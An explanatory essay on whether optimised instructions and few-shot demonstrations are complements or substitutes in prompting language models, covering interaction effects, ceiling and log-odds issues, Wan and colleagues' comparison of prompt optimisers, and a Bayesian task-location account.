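# Optimised instructions and few-shot demonstrations: complements or substitutes in eliciting what language models can do

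## Instructions, demonstrations, and what it means for their gains to add up

A prompt, the text given to a large language model, can contain an *instruction*, which describes the task in words, and *demonstrations*, which are solved examples of the task placed before the question the model has to answer. The wording of the instruction and the choice of demonstrations both affect how well the model does, so researchers have written programs that search for better ones. These searches are called *instruction optimisation* and *demonstration optimisation*. Both score candidates on questions with known answers, and both raise accuracy on many tasks. Whether their gains add up when both are used is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of what a model can do.

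In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) use the simple example of naming a country's capital to illustrate how two prompts with almost no text in common can specify the same task.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | Name the capital of the country. Egypt → |
| Demonstrations only | Japan → Tokyo; Chile → Santiago; France → Paris; Egypt → |
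| Both | Name the capital of the country. Japan → Tokyo; Chile → Santiago; France → Paris; Egypt → |

A capable model will produce "Cairo" in all three cases, but only the combined prompt specifies both the format and the rule. The instruction alone leaves the format open, since either a single word or a full sentence would comply. The demonstrations alone settle the format but leave the rule uncertain, because Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. If the question were Australia, the answer would be Canberra if the rule is to name the capital, and Sydney if it is to name the largest city.

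### The parts of a prompt

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write a prompt as

P(x) = [I, e1, ..., ek, x]

Here x is the new question (Egypt), I is the instruction, and e1 to ek are the k demonstrations, each a question with its answer and any working. The brackets mean only that the pieces follow one another in the text. In the combined prompt above, k is 3. A prompt with k = 0 is *zero-shot* and one with k demonstrations is *k-shot*. Some papers say "exemplar" or "shot" instead of "demonstration". Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation in *Optimization before Evaluation*, and point out that work on prompt optimisation usually counts the system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's role, as part of I.

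An optimiser searches over the contents of the brackets. It runs the model under many candidate prompts on a *validation set* of labelled questions and keeps the prompt with the highest average score. A separate *test set* is then used to measure how good that prompt is. Wan and colleagues start from a plain *seed instruction*, "Let's think step by step." The instruction optimisers in their study have a second model propose new wordings, in some cases using the first model's mistakes. Their demonstration optimisers try combinations of *bootstrapped demonstrations*, which are the model's own outputs on validation questions it answered correctly. The labelled data used to optimise instructions can therefore also supply demonstrations.

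### Why models respond to either part

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the term *in-context learning* for picking up a task from the prompt. The model reads an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and continues the text without any change to its weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as the setting allowed. Brown and colleagues used "learning" loosely, leaving open whether the model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

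Some authors now use the term for demonstrations alone, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the older, wider sense in *From Copying to Composition*. They built a test in which copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and following the rule in the prompt gives another. About a third of their 17 models preferred the copied answer, which is a reason not to assume that a demonstration works by conveying a rule.

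Davidson and colleagues report that models can use demonstrations straight after pretraining but need further training to follow instructions. Pretraining gives a model practice in continuing text, and a bare command is often awkward to continue. *Instruction tuning* is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets, with ten hand-written phrasings for each, and tested it on held-out kinds of task. With no demonstrations for either model, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. How much an instruction can add therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

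A *chain of thought* is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put such steps between the question and the answer in each demonstration. In their best-known example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that two cans hold six balls and then adds five and six. Eight demonstrations in this style more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

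A few words of instruction can also elicit chain of thought, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes of the phrase "Let's think step by step". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit requests to reason later replaced worked-out demonstrations. Chain of thought can therefore come from either the instruction I or the demonstrations e1 to ek. This is one plausible way for their gains to overlap, since demonstrations of reasoning have less to add if the instruction already gets the model to reason. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before answering, need neither the instruction nor the demonstrations to do so.

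### A score belongs to a model and a prompt

Benchmark tables list models beside scores, as if the score were a property of the model in the way that weight is a property of a brick. Sadjoli and colleagues write out what the number is. For a model M and n test questions,

S = (1/n) × Σ J(yi, M(P(xi)))

where J compares the model's output on question xi with the correct answer yi. The prompt P sits inside the formula. Most benchmarks use one fixed template for every model, which keeps the comparison tidy and still leaves P in the result. When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised the prompt for each model separately, the rankings changed.

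The software around the prompt can also affect scores, sometimes greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. At the maximum level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. It scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither gain came from a better instruction or better demonstrations, but a reported score is incomplete without a description of the harness and prompt used to obtain it.

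### The two-by-two grid

To find out whether two gains add, an experimenter needs four scores, all from the same model on the same test questions.

| | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed instruction** | S(neither) | S(demonstrations only) |
| **Optimised instruction** | S(instruction only) | S(both) |

The "neither" and "demonstrations only" conditions both still contain the seed instruction, and a good seed leaves less for instruction optimisation to gain. The right-hand column also needs a specification of how the demonstrations were chosen, because three solved cases drawn at random and three selected by a search are different treatments and can give different results.

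Brown and colleagues ran an early experiment similar to this grid. They asked models to remove random symbols from a word, with and without a description of the task, while varying the number of demonstrations. Performance improved with the description and with more demonstrations. However, their comparison tests whether having an instruction helps at all, while people using an optimiser want to know how much a better instruction helps.

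The *interaction* is the joint gain minus the sum of the two separate gains. Written in terms of the four cells, it comes to

interaction = S(both) − S(instruction only) − S(demonstrations only) + S(neither)

The same quantity has a second reading, which is often easier to think with. Take what the optimised instruction adds when demonstrations are present, and subtract what it adds when they are absent. (Swapping the words "instruction" and "demonstrations" gives the same number.)

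Suppose a model scores 50 without an optimised instruction or demonstrations, 60 with only the instruction, and 65 with only the demonstrations. The instruction adds 10 points and the demonstrations add 15, so if the gains add up, the model should score 75 with both.

| S(both) | Interaction | Added by the instruction on top of demonstrations | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5 | 15 | Super-additive |
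| 75 | 0 | 10 | Additive |
| 70 | −5 | 5 | Sub-additive |
| 65 | −10 | 0 | Full substitution |

With a joint score of 65, the instruction still works on its own but adds nothing once the demonstrations are there. With a joint score of 62, the two methods interfere, and anyone who ran both searches would have scored higher by stopping after the demonstrations.

Estimates of the interaction are noisy. On 200 test questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so an interaction calculated from four independent scores of that kind has a standard error of more than 6. Using the same questions in all four cells usually reduces this error, but an interaction of 5 points in either direction, on one task of that size, is still weak evidence that instructions and demonstrations are complements or substitutes.

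### Two senses of "complementary"

"Both together score best" is a weaker claim than "the gains add". In the toy case, the first claim is true for any joint score above 65. At 66, the interaction is −9, because the instruction adds only one point to the demonstrations' score instead of ten. The methods are complementary in the *weak sense* if using both beats using either one, and in the *strong sense* if the interaction is zero or positive. The literature tends to use one word for both senses, so readers can easily infer the strong claim from an experiment that supports only the weak one.

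Wan and colleagues write that optimising both parts is "greater than the sum of its parts", which, taken literally, is a claim of super-additivity. Their supporting experiment fixes a budget of 32 prompt evaluations and finds that dividing it between instructions and demonstrations works better than using it all on one of them. This shows that the gains add up only in the weak sense. The comparison also differs from the one in the grid, where the joint cell can use as many evaluations as both separate searches combined.

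In the instruction-tuning paper, Wei and colleagues call demonstrations "a complementary method" for improving FLAN. They compared FLAN with and without demonstrations and found that demonstrations improved performance on every group of tasks. This shows that a model trained to follow instructions can still benefit from demonstrations, but the comparison covers only two of the four conditions needed to compute an interaction.

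Davidson and colleagues extracted a "function vector" for each form of prompt from the model's internal activity. Adding such a vector to the model's activity on another input pushes the model towards the task. Adding the instruction and demonstration vectors together usually worked better than adding either one, which they describe as "complementary benefits". But in a control, adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models and tests, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger push rather than from different information.

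The weak sense is often enough for someone choosing a prompt to deploy. If instructions and demonstrations together score best and the extra tokens are affordable, they can use both. Someone who has optimised only the instruction, and wants to know how far its score falls short, needs the size of the interaction.

### Ceilings and log-odds

Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and this alone can make two gains look as if they overlap. If a model scores 80% with neither method, 90% with the optimised instruction alone and 92% with demonstrations alone, adding the gains predicts 102%. The interaction will therefore be negative even if the two methods fix different kinds of mistake.

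A common remedy is to measure on a second scale. The *odds* of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is accuracy as a fraction. Log-odds have no upper limit. As accuracy approaches 100%, each further point counts for more, which fits the fact that going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly touches them. Gains that add in log-odds multiply in odds. In the example, the odds start at 4, the instruction raises them to 9 (a factor of 2.25) and the demonstrations raise them to 11.5 (a factor of 2.875). Both factors together give odds of about 25.9, or an accuracy of 96.3%. So a joint score of 97 is sub-additive by 5 percentage points and super-additive in log-odds, on the same data.

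The choice of scale matters much less near the middle of the range. For the earlier toy case, with scores of 50, 60 and 65, additivity in log-odds predicts a joint score of 73.6, while additivity in percentage points predicts 75.

This problem is an old one in psychology. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a result in response probabilities is interesting only insofar as it reflects some underlying component, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. *Buy three but get only two* explains that in a two-by-two design, two effects that add in the underlying quantity can appear to interact when the measure is a nonlinear function of that quantity. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call such interactions "removable" and list among their sources right-or-wrong outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings, all of which are features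 of benchmark accuracy.

Log-odds remove the compression of gains near 100% accuracy, but there is no theoretical reason to expect the gains from an instruction and a set of demonstrations to add on that scale. Percentage points also have a practical meaning, the number of extra questions answered correctly per hundred. It is sensible to compute both and to be suspicious of a conclusion that holds on only one scale.

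Some verdicts do not depend on the scale. If the joint score is lower than the score with demonstrations alone, the optimised instruction helps without demonstrations and hurts with them, and this remains true under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. Exact full substitution also holds on any scale, because equal scores stay equal. When both methods still help and the question is how much, the choice of scale can change whether they count as complements or substitutes.

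## The view that well-chosen demonstrations do most of the work

By 2024, research on automatic prompt optimisation focused mostly on rewriting instructions. Wan and colleagues think the field was neglecting the easier half of the problem, which is choosing demonstrations. In their experiments, a plain instruction with three well-chosen demonstrations usually did at least as well as an instruction rewritten by a far more elaborate program. They conclude that choosing good demonstrations can matter more than how the instruction is worded. The strength of this conclusion depends partly on what the competing programs do, because some of them don't clearly separate instructions from demonstrations.

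### How programs search for a better instruction

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a program that shows a language model a few solved cases and asks which instruction could have produced those answers. The program runs the target model with each proposed instruction on a sample of labelled questions, drops the low scorers and tests the rest on more questions. In an optional loop, a model paraphrases the best instructions and the program scores the paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues found that this loop raised the average score of the instructions but rarely the top score, and they left it off by default.

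Wan and colleagues' version of APE skips the step of guessing instructions and instead repeatedly rewords a seed instruction, "Let's think step by step." Guessed instructions described the tasks well enough, but Google's PaLM 2 tended to answer them without writing any reasoning. Its average accuracy was 56.7% with guessed instructions and 60.3% with the seed.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that uses a prompt's errors to revise it, which paraphrasing alone does not do. The target model answers a batch of labelled questions, and the program collects the ones it got wrong. The program then prompts a model to describe what in the prompt could have caused those mistakes, edit the prompt to fix that fault, and paraphrase the edited version. Pryzant and colleagues call the description of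 the fault a "gradient", by analogy with the mathematical method, although nobody computes a derivative. Each prompt has many successors, so the program keeps only the best four for the next round, a procedure known as beam search. On four classification tasks, including detecting attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average.

OPRO, from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, omits the diagnosis. The optimiser model receives a few sample questions and a list of earlier instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best. It then writes new instructions intended to score higher, which are scored and added to the list. The best-known instruction found this way is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, a version of PaLM 2 scored 80.2% on the mathematical word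 problems of GSM8K. The same model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% with no instruction. A longer wording of the same advice, taken from Zhou and colleagues, scored only 58.8%. The model had no instruction tuning, which may partly explain why such similar instructions produced such different scores.

PromptAgent, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAgent*, describe as planning, also edits prompts in response to errors, but it looks several edits ahead. It grows a tree in which each node is a version of the prompt and each branch is an edit. Starting from the root, it repeatedly follows the edit with the highest value of

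Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s′))

where s is the current prompt, a is an edit and s′ is the prompt that results. Q is the average reward on the paths that have run through that edit, with the accuracy of each prompt as the reward. N counts visits, so the second term is large for prompts the search has hardly tried, and c sets how much that counts. When the program reaches a prompt with no branches, it generates several edits, follows the best of them down to a fixed depth, and then updates Q along the whole path. Wang and colleagues wanted this lookahead because some error feedback puts details of particular questions into the prompt, and such details generalise badly.

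### How programs search for better demonstrations

A labelled dataset usually contains questions and final answers but no working. *Bootstrapping* has the model generate the working. In the version built into the DSPy programming framework (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), the program runs the model on training questions, checks each final answer, and keeps the complete outputs that pass as candidate demonstrations. The check covers only the answer, so an output with bad reasoning can pass if its answer happens to be right.

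On GSM8K, Khattab and colleagues found that demonstrations containing GPT-3.5's own worked solutions worked as well as those containing human-written ones. They asked the model to reason before answering. On their development questions, it scored 50.0% with no demonstrations and 63.0% with eight random question-and-answer pairs. Adding human-written reasoning raised this to 78.6%, while bootstrapped demonstrations, which used the model's own reasoning, reached 80.3%. On the test set, the model scored 72.4% with human-written reasoning and 72.9% with bootstrapped demonstrations.

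One way for a program to choose demonstrations from a pool is retrieval, which looks up the solved cases most similar to each new question. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) gives an early result in its favour. On 100 trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten closest training examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. That result doesn't show whether retrieval beats random choice. Wan and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, which scored 66.09% with the three nearest demonstrations and 66.91% with three random ones. Their pool held only a few dozen candidates, so the nearest may not have been very near. Choosing demonstrations to be as varied as possible also did no better than random choice, at 66.74%.

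The other two methods make no assumption about what a good demonstration looks like. *Random search* draws many sets of demonstrations, scores each on the validation questions and keeps the best. *Mutation* starts with eight random sets, picks the best, makes eight copies of it with one demonstration swapped in each, and repeats. Both are crude, and 32 trials test only a small fraction of the possible sets. If a model answers 30 of 50 validation questions correctly, those 30 can form 4,060 different sets of three, ignoring order.

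### The comparison

Wan and colleagues ran these methods on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, arithmetic and language that were difficult for earlier models. They used 20% of each task's questions (50 for most tasks) for validation and the rest for testing. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with its official validation sets, which are much smaller. Each search could evaluate 32 prompts, running the target model over the whole validation set for each one. The demonstration methods used three demonstrations. Only the instruction methods needed a second, stronger model, which wrote the new wordings.

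The target models were PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a smaller check on GPT-3.5. All four are now outdated, and only the differences between their scores are still of interest. In the table, "rewritten" means an instruction from ProTeGi, the best of the instruction optimisers on PaLM 2.

| Model and benchmark | Seed, no demonstrations | Rewritten, no demonstrations | Seed, random demonstrations | Rewritten, random demonstrations | Seed, random search |
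|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.30 | 68.13 | 66.91 | 70.81 | 71.16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.14 | 65.91 | 71.12 | 72.72 | 75.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.07 | 80.39 | 80.02 | 82.40 | 83.25 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 58.99 | 68.90 | 68.59 | 72.23 | 76.79 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.77 | 69.73 | 72.06 | 70.82 | 72.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MMLU | 69.06 | 68.63 | 70.31 | 71.56 | 71.38 |

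On PaLM 2, the other three instruction optimisers scored between 63.04% (OPRO) and 65.66% (PromptAgent) without demonstrations. Mutation scored 72.92%, higher than random search. Optimising both instructions and demonstrations produced the highest score, but the claim here is about what each does separately.

On their conference slides, Wan and colleagues sum up their case with the inequality 70.81 < 71.16. The first number is the score of ProTeGi, the best instruction optimiser, with random demonstrations, which is how its developers used it. The second is the score of the unchanged seed instruction with the best of 32 random sets of demonstrations. It is remarkable that a much simpler method keeps up with ProTeGi, but a lead of 0.35 points is very weak evidence that it is better. When Wan and colleagues halved the search budget, random search scored 71.34%, slightly more than with the full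 budget, so differences of this size are noise. Mutation's lead of 2.1 points over the rewritten instruction is more convincing, but it shrinks to 0.7 with half the budget. Task by task, the seed instruction with mutation beat ProTeGi with random demonstrations on 14 of the 26 tasks, lost on 10 and tied on two.

The evidence from the other models is stronger. Random search on the seed instruction is ahead in five of the six rows, by 3 points on Gemini 1.0 Pro and by more than 4 on GPT-3.5. It trails only for Gemini 1.0 Pro on MMLU, by 0.2.

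In the same table, much of the gain comes from having any correct worked solutions in the prompt, though the choice of demonstrations also matters. In every row, adding three random demonstrations raised the seed's score more than the further step of choosing them by random search. On PaLM 2, the first step added 6.6 points and the second 4.3. Without the second step, demonstrations would have scored below ProTeGi on three of the four BIG-Bench Hard rows, though two of those margins are under half a point.

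Some of the gain from demonstrations may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The scoring program looked for the final answer between two markers. Every prompt told the model to put it there, but a demonstration also shows the markers in use. If a model without demonstrations sometimes reached the right answer but failed to mark it, the gain would include those cases, and an evaluator would be wrong to attribute all of it to better problem-solving.

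### Imitation of answer patterns

Wan and colleagues' main explanation is that models copy a pattern of working more reliably than they follow a description of one. Their best example is *web_of_lies*, a task made of puzzles about who is truthful. In one of them, Maybelle is known to be truthful. Antwan vouches for Maybelle and Audrie vouches for Antwan, but Ryan calls Audrie a liar and Delfina calls Ryan one. Is Delfina truthful? (She is.)

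With the seed instruction alone, PaLM 2 scored about 55%, close to guessing. In the outputs Wan and colleagues print, it started with the last speaker, assumed that person was truthful, worked backwards and lost track. The winning demonstrations start with the first speaker and work out on each line whether one person is lying, always in the same form: Ryan says Audrie lies, so Ryan lies. With these demonstrations, PaLM 2 used the same form on new puzzles and scored 97%. ProTeGi's best instruction, which describes a similar procedure of checking one person's statement at each step, scored 82%.

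Here the choice of demonstrations was decisive, since three random ones gave only 65.5%. In other cases, demonstrations overrode an instruction. In *snarks*, the model has to pick the sarcastic statement from a pair, and step-by-step reasoning tends not to help. The best prompt includes the instruction "We should move forward in stages", but its demonstrations give the answer immediately. The model did the same, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. In a causal judgement task, the best prompt follows "Let's think step by step." with three demonstrations that answer yes or no immediately.

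This also helps explain why rules of thumb such as choosing similar or varied demonstrations did no better than chance. If demonstrations with line-by-line working help on one task and demonstrations with only the answer help on another, no single rule will find the right ones for both, but a search that measures accuracy can.

A third example is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. In *tracking_shuffled_objects*, seven people repeatedly swap partners or possessions, and the model must identify who ends up with what. Wan and colleagues report a rise from 38% to 86% with demonstrations that restate, after each swap, what both people had before and have now. But those demonstrations were paired with an instruction from APE, "Let's follow a step-by-step process," and the same search starting from the seed instruction reached only 43%.

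This is probably because the model writes bootstrapped demonstrations while following the instruction, so an instruction that produces tidier working also produces tidier demonstrations. Something similar may have happened in *web_of_lies*, where ProTeGi's instruction with three random demonstrations scored 97.5%, the same as the seed instruction after a search over demonstrations. An optimised instruction may help partly by improving the pool of demonstrations, and if so, when we compare only final prompts, we will attribute some of the instruction's effect to the demonstrations.

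### Examples hidden inside instructions

There is also a confusion in the opposite direction, and it favours Wan and colleagues' view. They found that many of the best prompts the instruction optimisers wrote contained solved examples.

The clearest case is *hyperbaton*, a task about the order of English adjectives, where the model must recognise that "small archaic square leather sock" is right and "archaic small leather square sock" is wrong. ProTeGi's best instruction opens with a list of rules that puts opinion before size and a mnemonic that reverses them. Four solved questions follow, with leftover notes from the optimisation process, such as one recording that the correct label was *a* and the model had predicted *b*. The optimiser model was supposed to draw a general lesson from these mistakes, but it copied them into the instruction instead.

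Wan and colleagues then cut the prompt in two and tested each half.

| Prompt for *hyperbaton* | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed instruction | 55.5% |
| Rules without the copied examples | 71.0% |
| Copied examples without the rules | 80.5% |
| Full prompt | 84.5% |

The examples alone recover most of the gain, and adding the rules raises the score by another 4 points. Without any examples, the rules improve on the seed by 15.5 points. The full prompt would have scored 96% if the two gains had added up in percentage points, or 89% if they had added up in log-odds, and it scored below both. With 200 test questions this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the rules and examples largely conveyed the same information.

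Some optimised "instructions" contained no rules. For a multi-step arithmetic task, one optimiser produced a single algebra problem with a hint and a worked solution. PaLM 2 scored 74.5% with this prompt and 38.0% with the seed prompt, even though the task involves no algebra. The optimiser appears to have been PromptBreeder, which evolves prompts over hundreds of evaluations and can evolve demonstrations along with them. Its developers, quoted by Wan and colleagues, had noticed that when it evolves both, "the contexts dominate, and often the task-prompts drift into nonsense."

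This is unsurprising given how the methods work. ProTeGi and PromptAgent show the optimiser model questions that the target model got wrong, and OPRO shows it sample questions from the task. Later methods also show the optimiser task questions. *PrefPO* (2026) gives it real BIG-Bench Hard questions with the model's responses under two competing instructions, and the optimiser then rewrites the worse instruction. APE, as Wan and colleagues ran it, only paraphrased the seed instruction, without using task questions to write the new versions. Its gain on PaLM 2 without demonstrations, 4.7 points against ProTeGi's 7.8, may therefore be the better estimate of how much wording alone helped in this study.

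The distinction between instructions and demonstrations matters when testing whether their gains add. An instruction optimiser can write examples into the prompt, so an experiment that compares "instruction only" with "both" may in fact be comparing a prompt that has a few examples with one that has a few more. Someone who only wants a high score can ignore the distinction, since the prompt works equally well whatever its parts are called.

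### Scores that survive the test set

A search that picks the best of 32 prompts on 50 questions will choose one that scored well partly by chance. At 70% accuracy, a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the winner's validation score is usually too high. The *generalisation gap*, validation accuracy minus test accuracy for the chosen prompt, measures how much of the apparent gain disappears on new questions. Wan and colleagues found a smaller gap for optimised demonstrations than for optimised instructions in every combination of model and benchmark they compared. On MMLU, instruction optimisation raised validation accuracy at least as much as demonstration search did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test questions. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, ProTeGi's instruction scored slightly below the seed on the test set.

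This is one of their better arguments, because it suggests that a more powerful search would not by itself make instructions as effective as demonstrations. An optimiser that can write any instruction has more ways to overfit to 50 questions than one that can only pick three demonstrations from a list.

But part of the gap may be an artefact of how they ran ProTeGi, which took the model's mistakes from the same validation set later used to score the prompts. When the optimiser copies four of those mistakes into the instruction with the right answers attached, the model can look up the answers. That could add 8 points on a 50-question validation set and nothing on the test set. Bootstrapped demonstrations also come from the validation set, but from questions the model had already answered correctly, so there is less to gain by looking them up. This problem is easy to avoid. *A Cross-Domain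 Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) shows the optimiser only failures from a training set and picks the winning prompt on a separate validation set. Wan and colleagues' data cannot settle whether instructions would still generalise worse than demonstrations if the data were separated this way.

They also tried validation sets of only five or ten questions. ProTeGi's instructions then did no better than the seed, while the seed with optimised demonstrations lost the least. Careful selection can explain little of this, because a model that gets 60% of five questions right produces only three bootstrapped demonstrations, and the prompt takes three. Similarly, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that choosing among prompts with only a handful of labels barely beat picking one at random, and that the chosen prompts were on average 5 to 7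 points worse than the best available. With very little data, the remaining benefit probably comes from having demonstrations at all.

### What the demonstrations cost, and what they competed against

The practical argument for demonstrations is strong. Bootstrapped demonstrations are a by-product of scoring instructions, so they require no further labelling. A score from an optimised instruction without demonstrations is therefore "zero-shot" only in a narrow sense, since the search has already used the labels. The remaining drawback of demonstrations is a longer prompt, which the user pays for on every question.

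Some prompt-optimisation tools now handle demonstrations as well as instructions. *promptolution* (2025) notes that OPRO and similar methods ignore demonstrations. Its software framework lets users add them to a finished instruction, chosen at random or by random search. Wan and colleagues, who work at Google, say the company's commercial prompt optimiser tunes instructions and demonstrations together.

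The general claim that demonstrations matter more than instructions is less secure, because it depends on how good the instructions were. The four optimisers date from 2022 and 2023, and the new instructions were written by PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A stronger model might properly diagnose errors that these models pasted into the instructions. The comparison was also limited to 32 evaluations and used a seed instruction that contains no information about any task. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all the tasks have short answers that a program can mark. Copying the layout of a worked solution clearly helps in *web_of_lies* but might hurt in a long piece of writing.

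*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) describes a newer instruction optimiser, SIMBA, which has the model compare its successful and unsuccessful attempts, derive explicit rules from the differences, and append them to the instruction. Sadjoli and colleagues used another newer optimiser, TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the critic, and accepted a new instruction only when it beat the previous one on validation questions. Wan and colleagues tested neither. GEPA, a later optimiser that rewrites only instructions, has produced a result that conflicts with theirs.

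## The view that demonstrations make the instruction redundant

Wan and colleagues think engineers should put more effort into demonstrations than into instructions, but they produced their best prompts by optimising both. A more radical view is that a few demonstrations make the instruction almost redundant. The reasoning is that a language model learned to translate, classify reviews and answer trivia questions in pretraining, so the prompt only has to indicate which of these tasks the user wants. Either an instruction or a few demonstrations can do that, so adding the other gives the model no new information.

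### Locating a task the model already knows

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a "few-shot learner" because its scores rose with the number of demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted that it was learning much from them. They argued that ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so if GPT-3 translates better after ten pairs, it is probably because the pairs make clear that the user wants a translation and in what layout. They called this "task location".

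Their evidence comes from one task, French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. They reran OpenAI's prompts and compared them with a bare layout of "French:", the sentence, then "English:". These are the scores for the larger of their two models, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Prompt | No demonstrations | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
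|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" only | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the bare layout, ten demonstrations added 0.1 points. One demonstration lowered the score by 5.7 points, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same story and carried its meaning into the translation.

This is weak support for a general theory. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than anything in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that prompt. Their reruns of the shorter prompts also scored well below OpenAI's published figures. And they concluded that a user could drop the demonstrations, which is the opposite of the view in this section's title. But if a prompt only locates a task, either the instruction or the demonstrations can make the other redundant.

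### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They assume that each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text runs. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which concept it is dealing with. The same habit then works on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", where the shared concept leads to "Polish". For a finite set of concepts, the prediction is a weighted average:

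p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights. After n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is

(p(θ) / p(θ*)) × exp(n × r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration, which is negative if the demonstrations fit θ* better than θ. The first factor is the prior, and it stays fixed while the second shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the wrong concepts drop out as n grows, provided that the demonstrations distinguish the concepts clearly enough to outweigh the oddity of a text that strings unrelated examples together.

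They also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as more were added, much like the drop Reynolds and McDonell saw with one demonstration. When the demonstrations followed a concept absent from pretraining, the models did not learn it, as expected if they can only select among concepts they have already learned.

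Their prompts contained no instructions. To extend the theory to instructions, we have to assume that an instruction works like a change in the prior, making some tasks more probable before the model processes the first demonstration.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is choosing between two tasks. Without an instruction, the odds on the right one are 1:1, and the instruction raises them to 4:1. Each demonstration is twice as probable under the right task as under the wrong one, so it doubles the odds:

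odds after k demonstrations = prior odds × 2^k

| Demonstrations | P(right task), no instruction | P(right task), with instruction | Added by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The instruction multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and each demonstration doubles them, so the instruction always has the same effect on the odds as two demonstrations. Adding either the instruction or two demonstrations raises accuracy from 50% to 80% when the prompt has no demonstrations, but adds almost nothing when it already has five.

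The view predicts an even smaller gain from instruction optimisation, which starts from an instruction that already works. If a better wording raises the prior odds from 4:1 to 8:1, it adds 0.09 to the probability without demonstrations and 0.004 with five.

At k = 2, the interaction is 0.94 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50, or −0.16. In log-odds it is zero, because the instruction and the demonstrations each multiply the odds of identifying the task. But benchmarks measure accuracy, and a model can identify the task and still get the answer wrong. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right task and 30% when it has the wrong one. Then the score is 60% with neither, 78% with either one and 86.5% with both. Adding the gains in log-odds would predict 89.3%, so the interaction is now negative in log-odds too, and a ceiling effect does not fully explain the redundancy.

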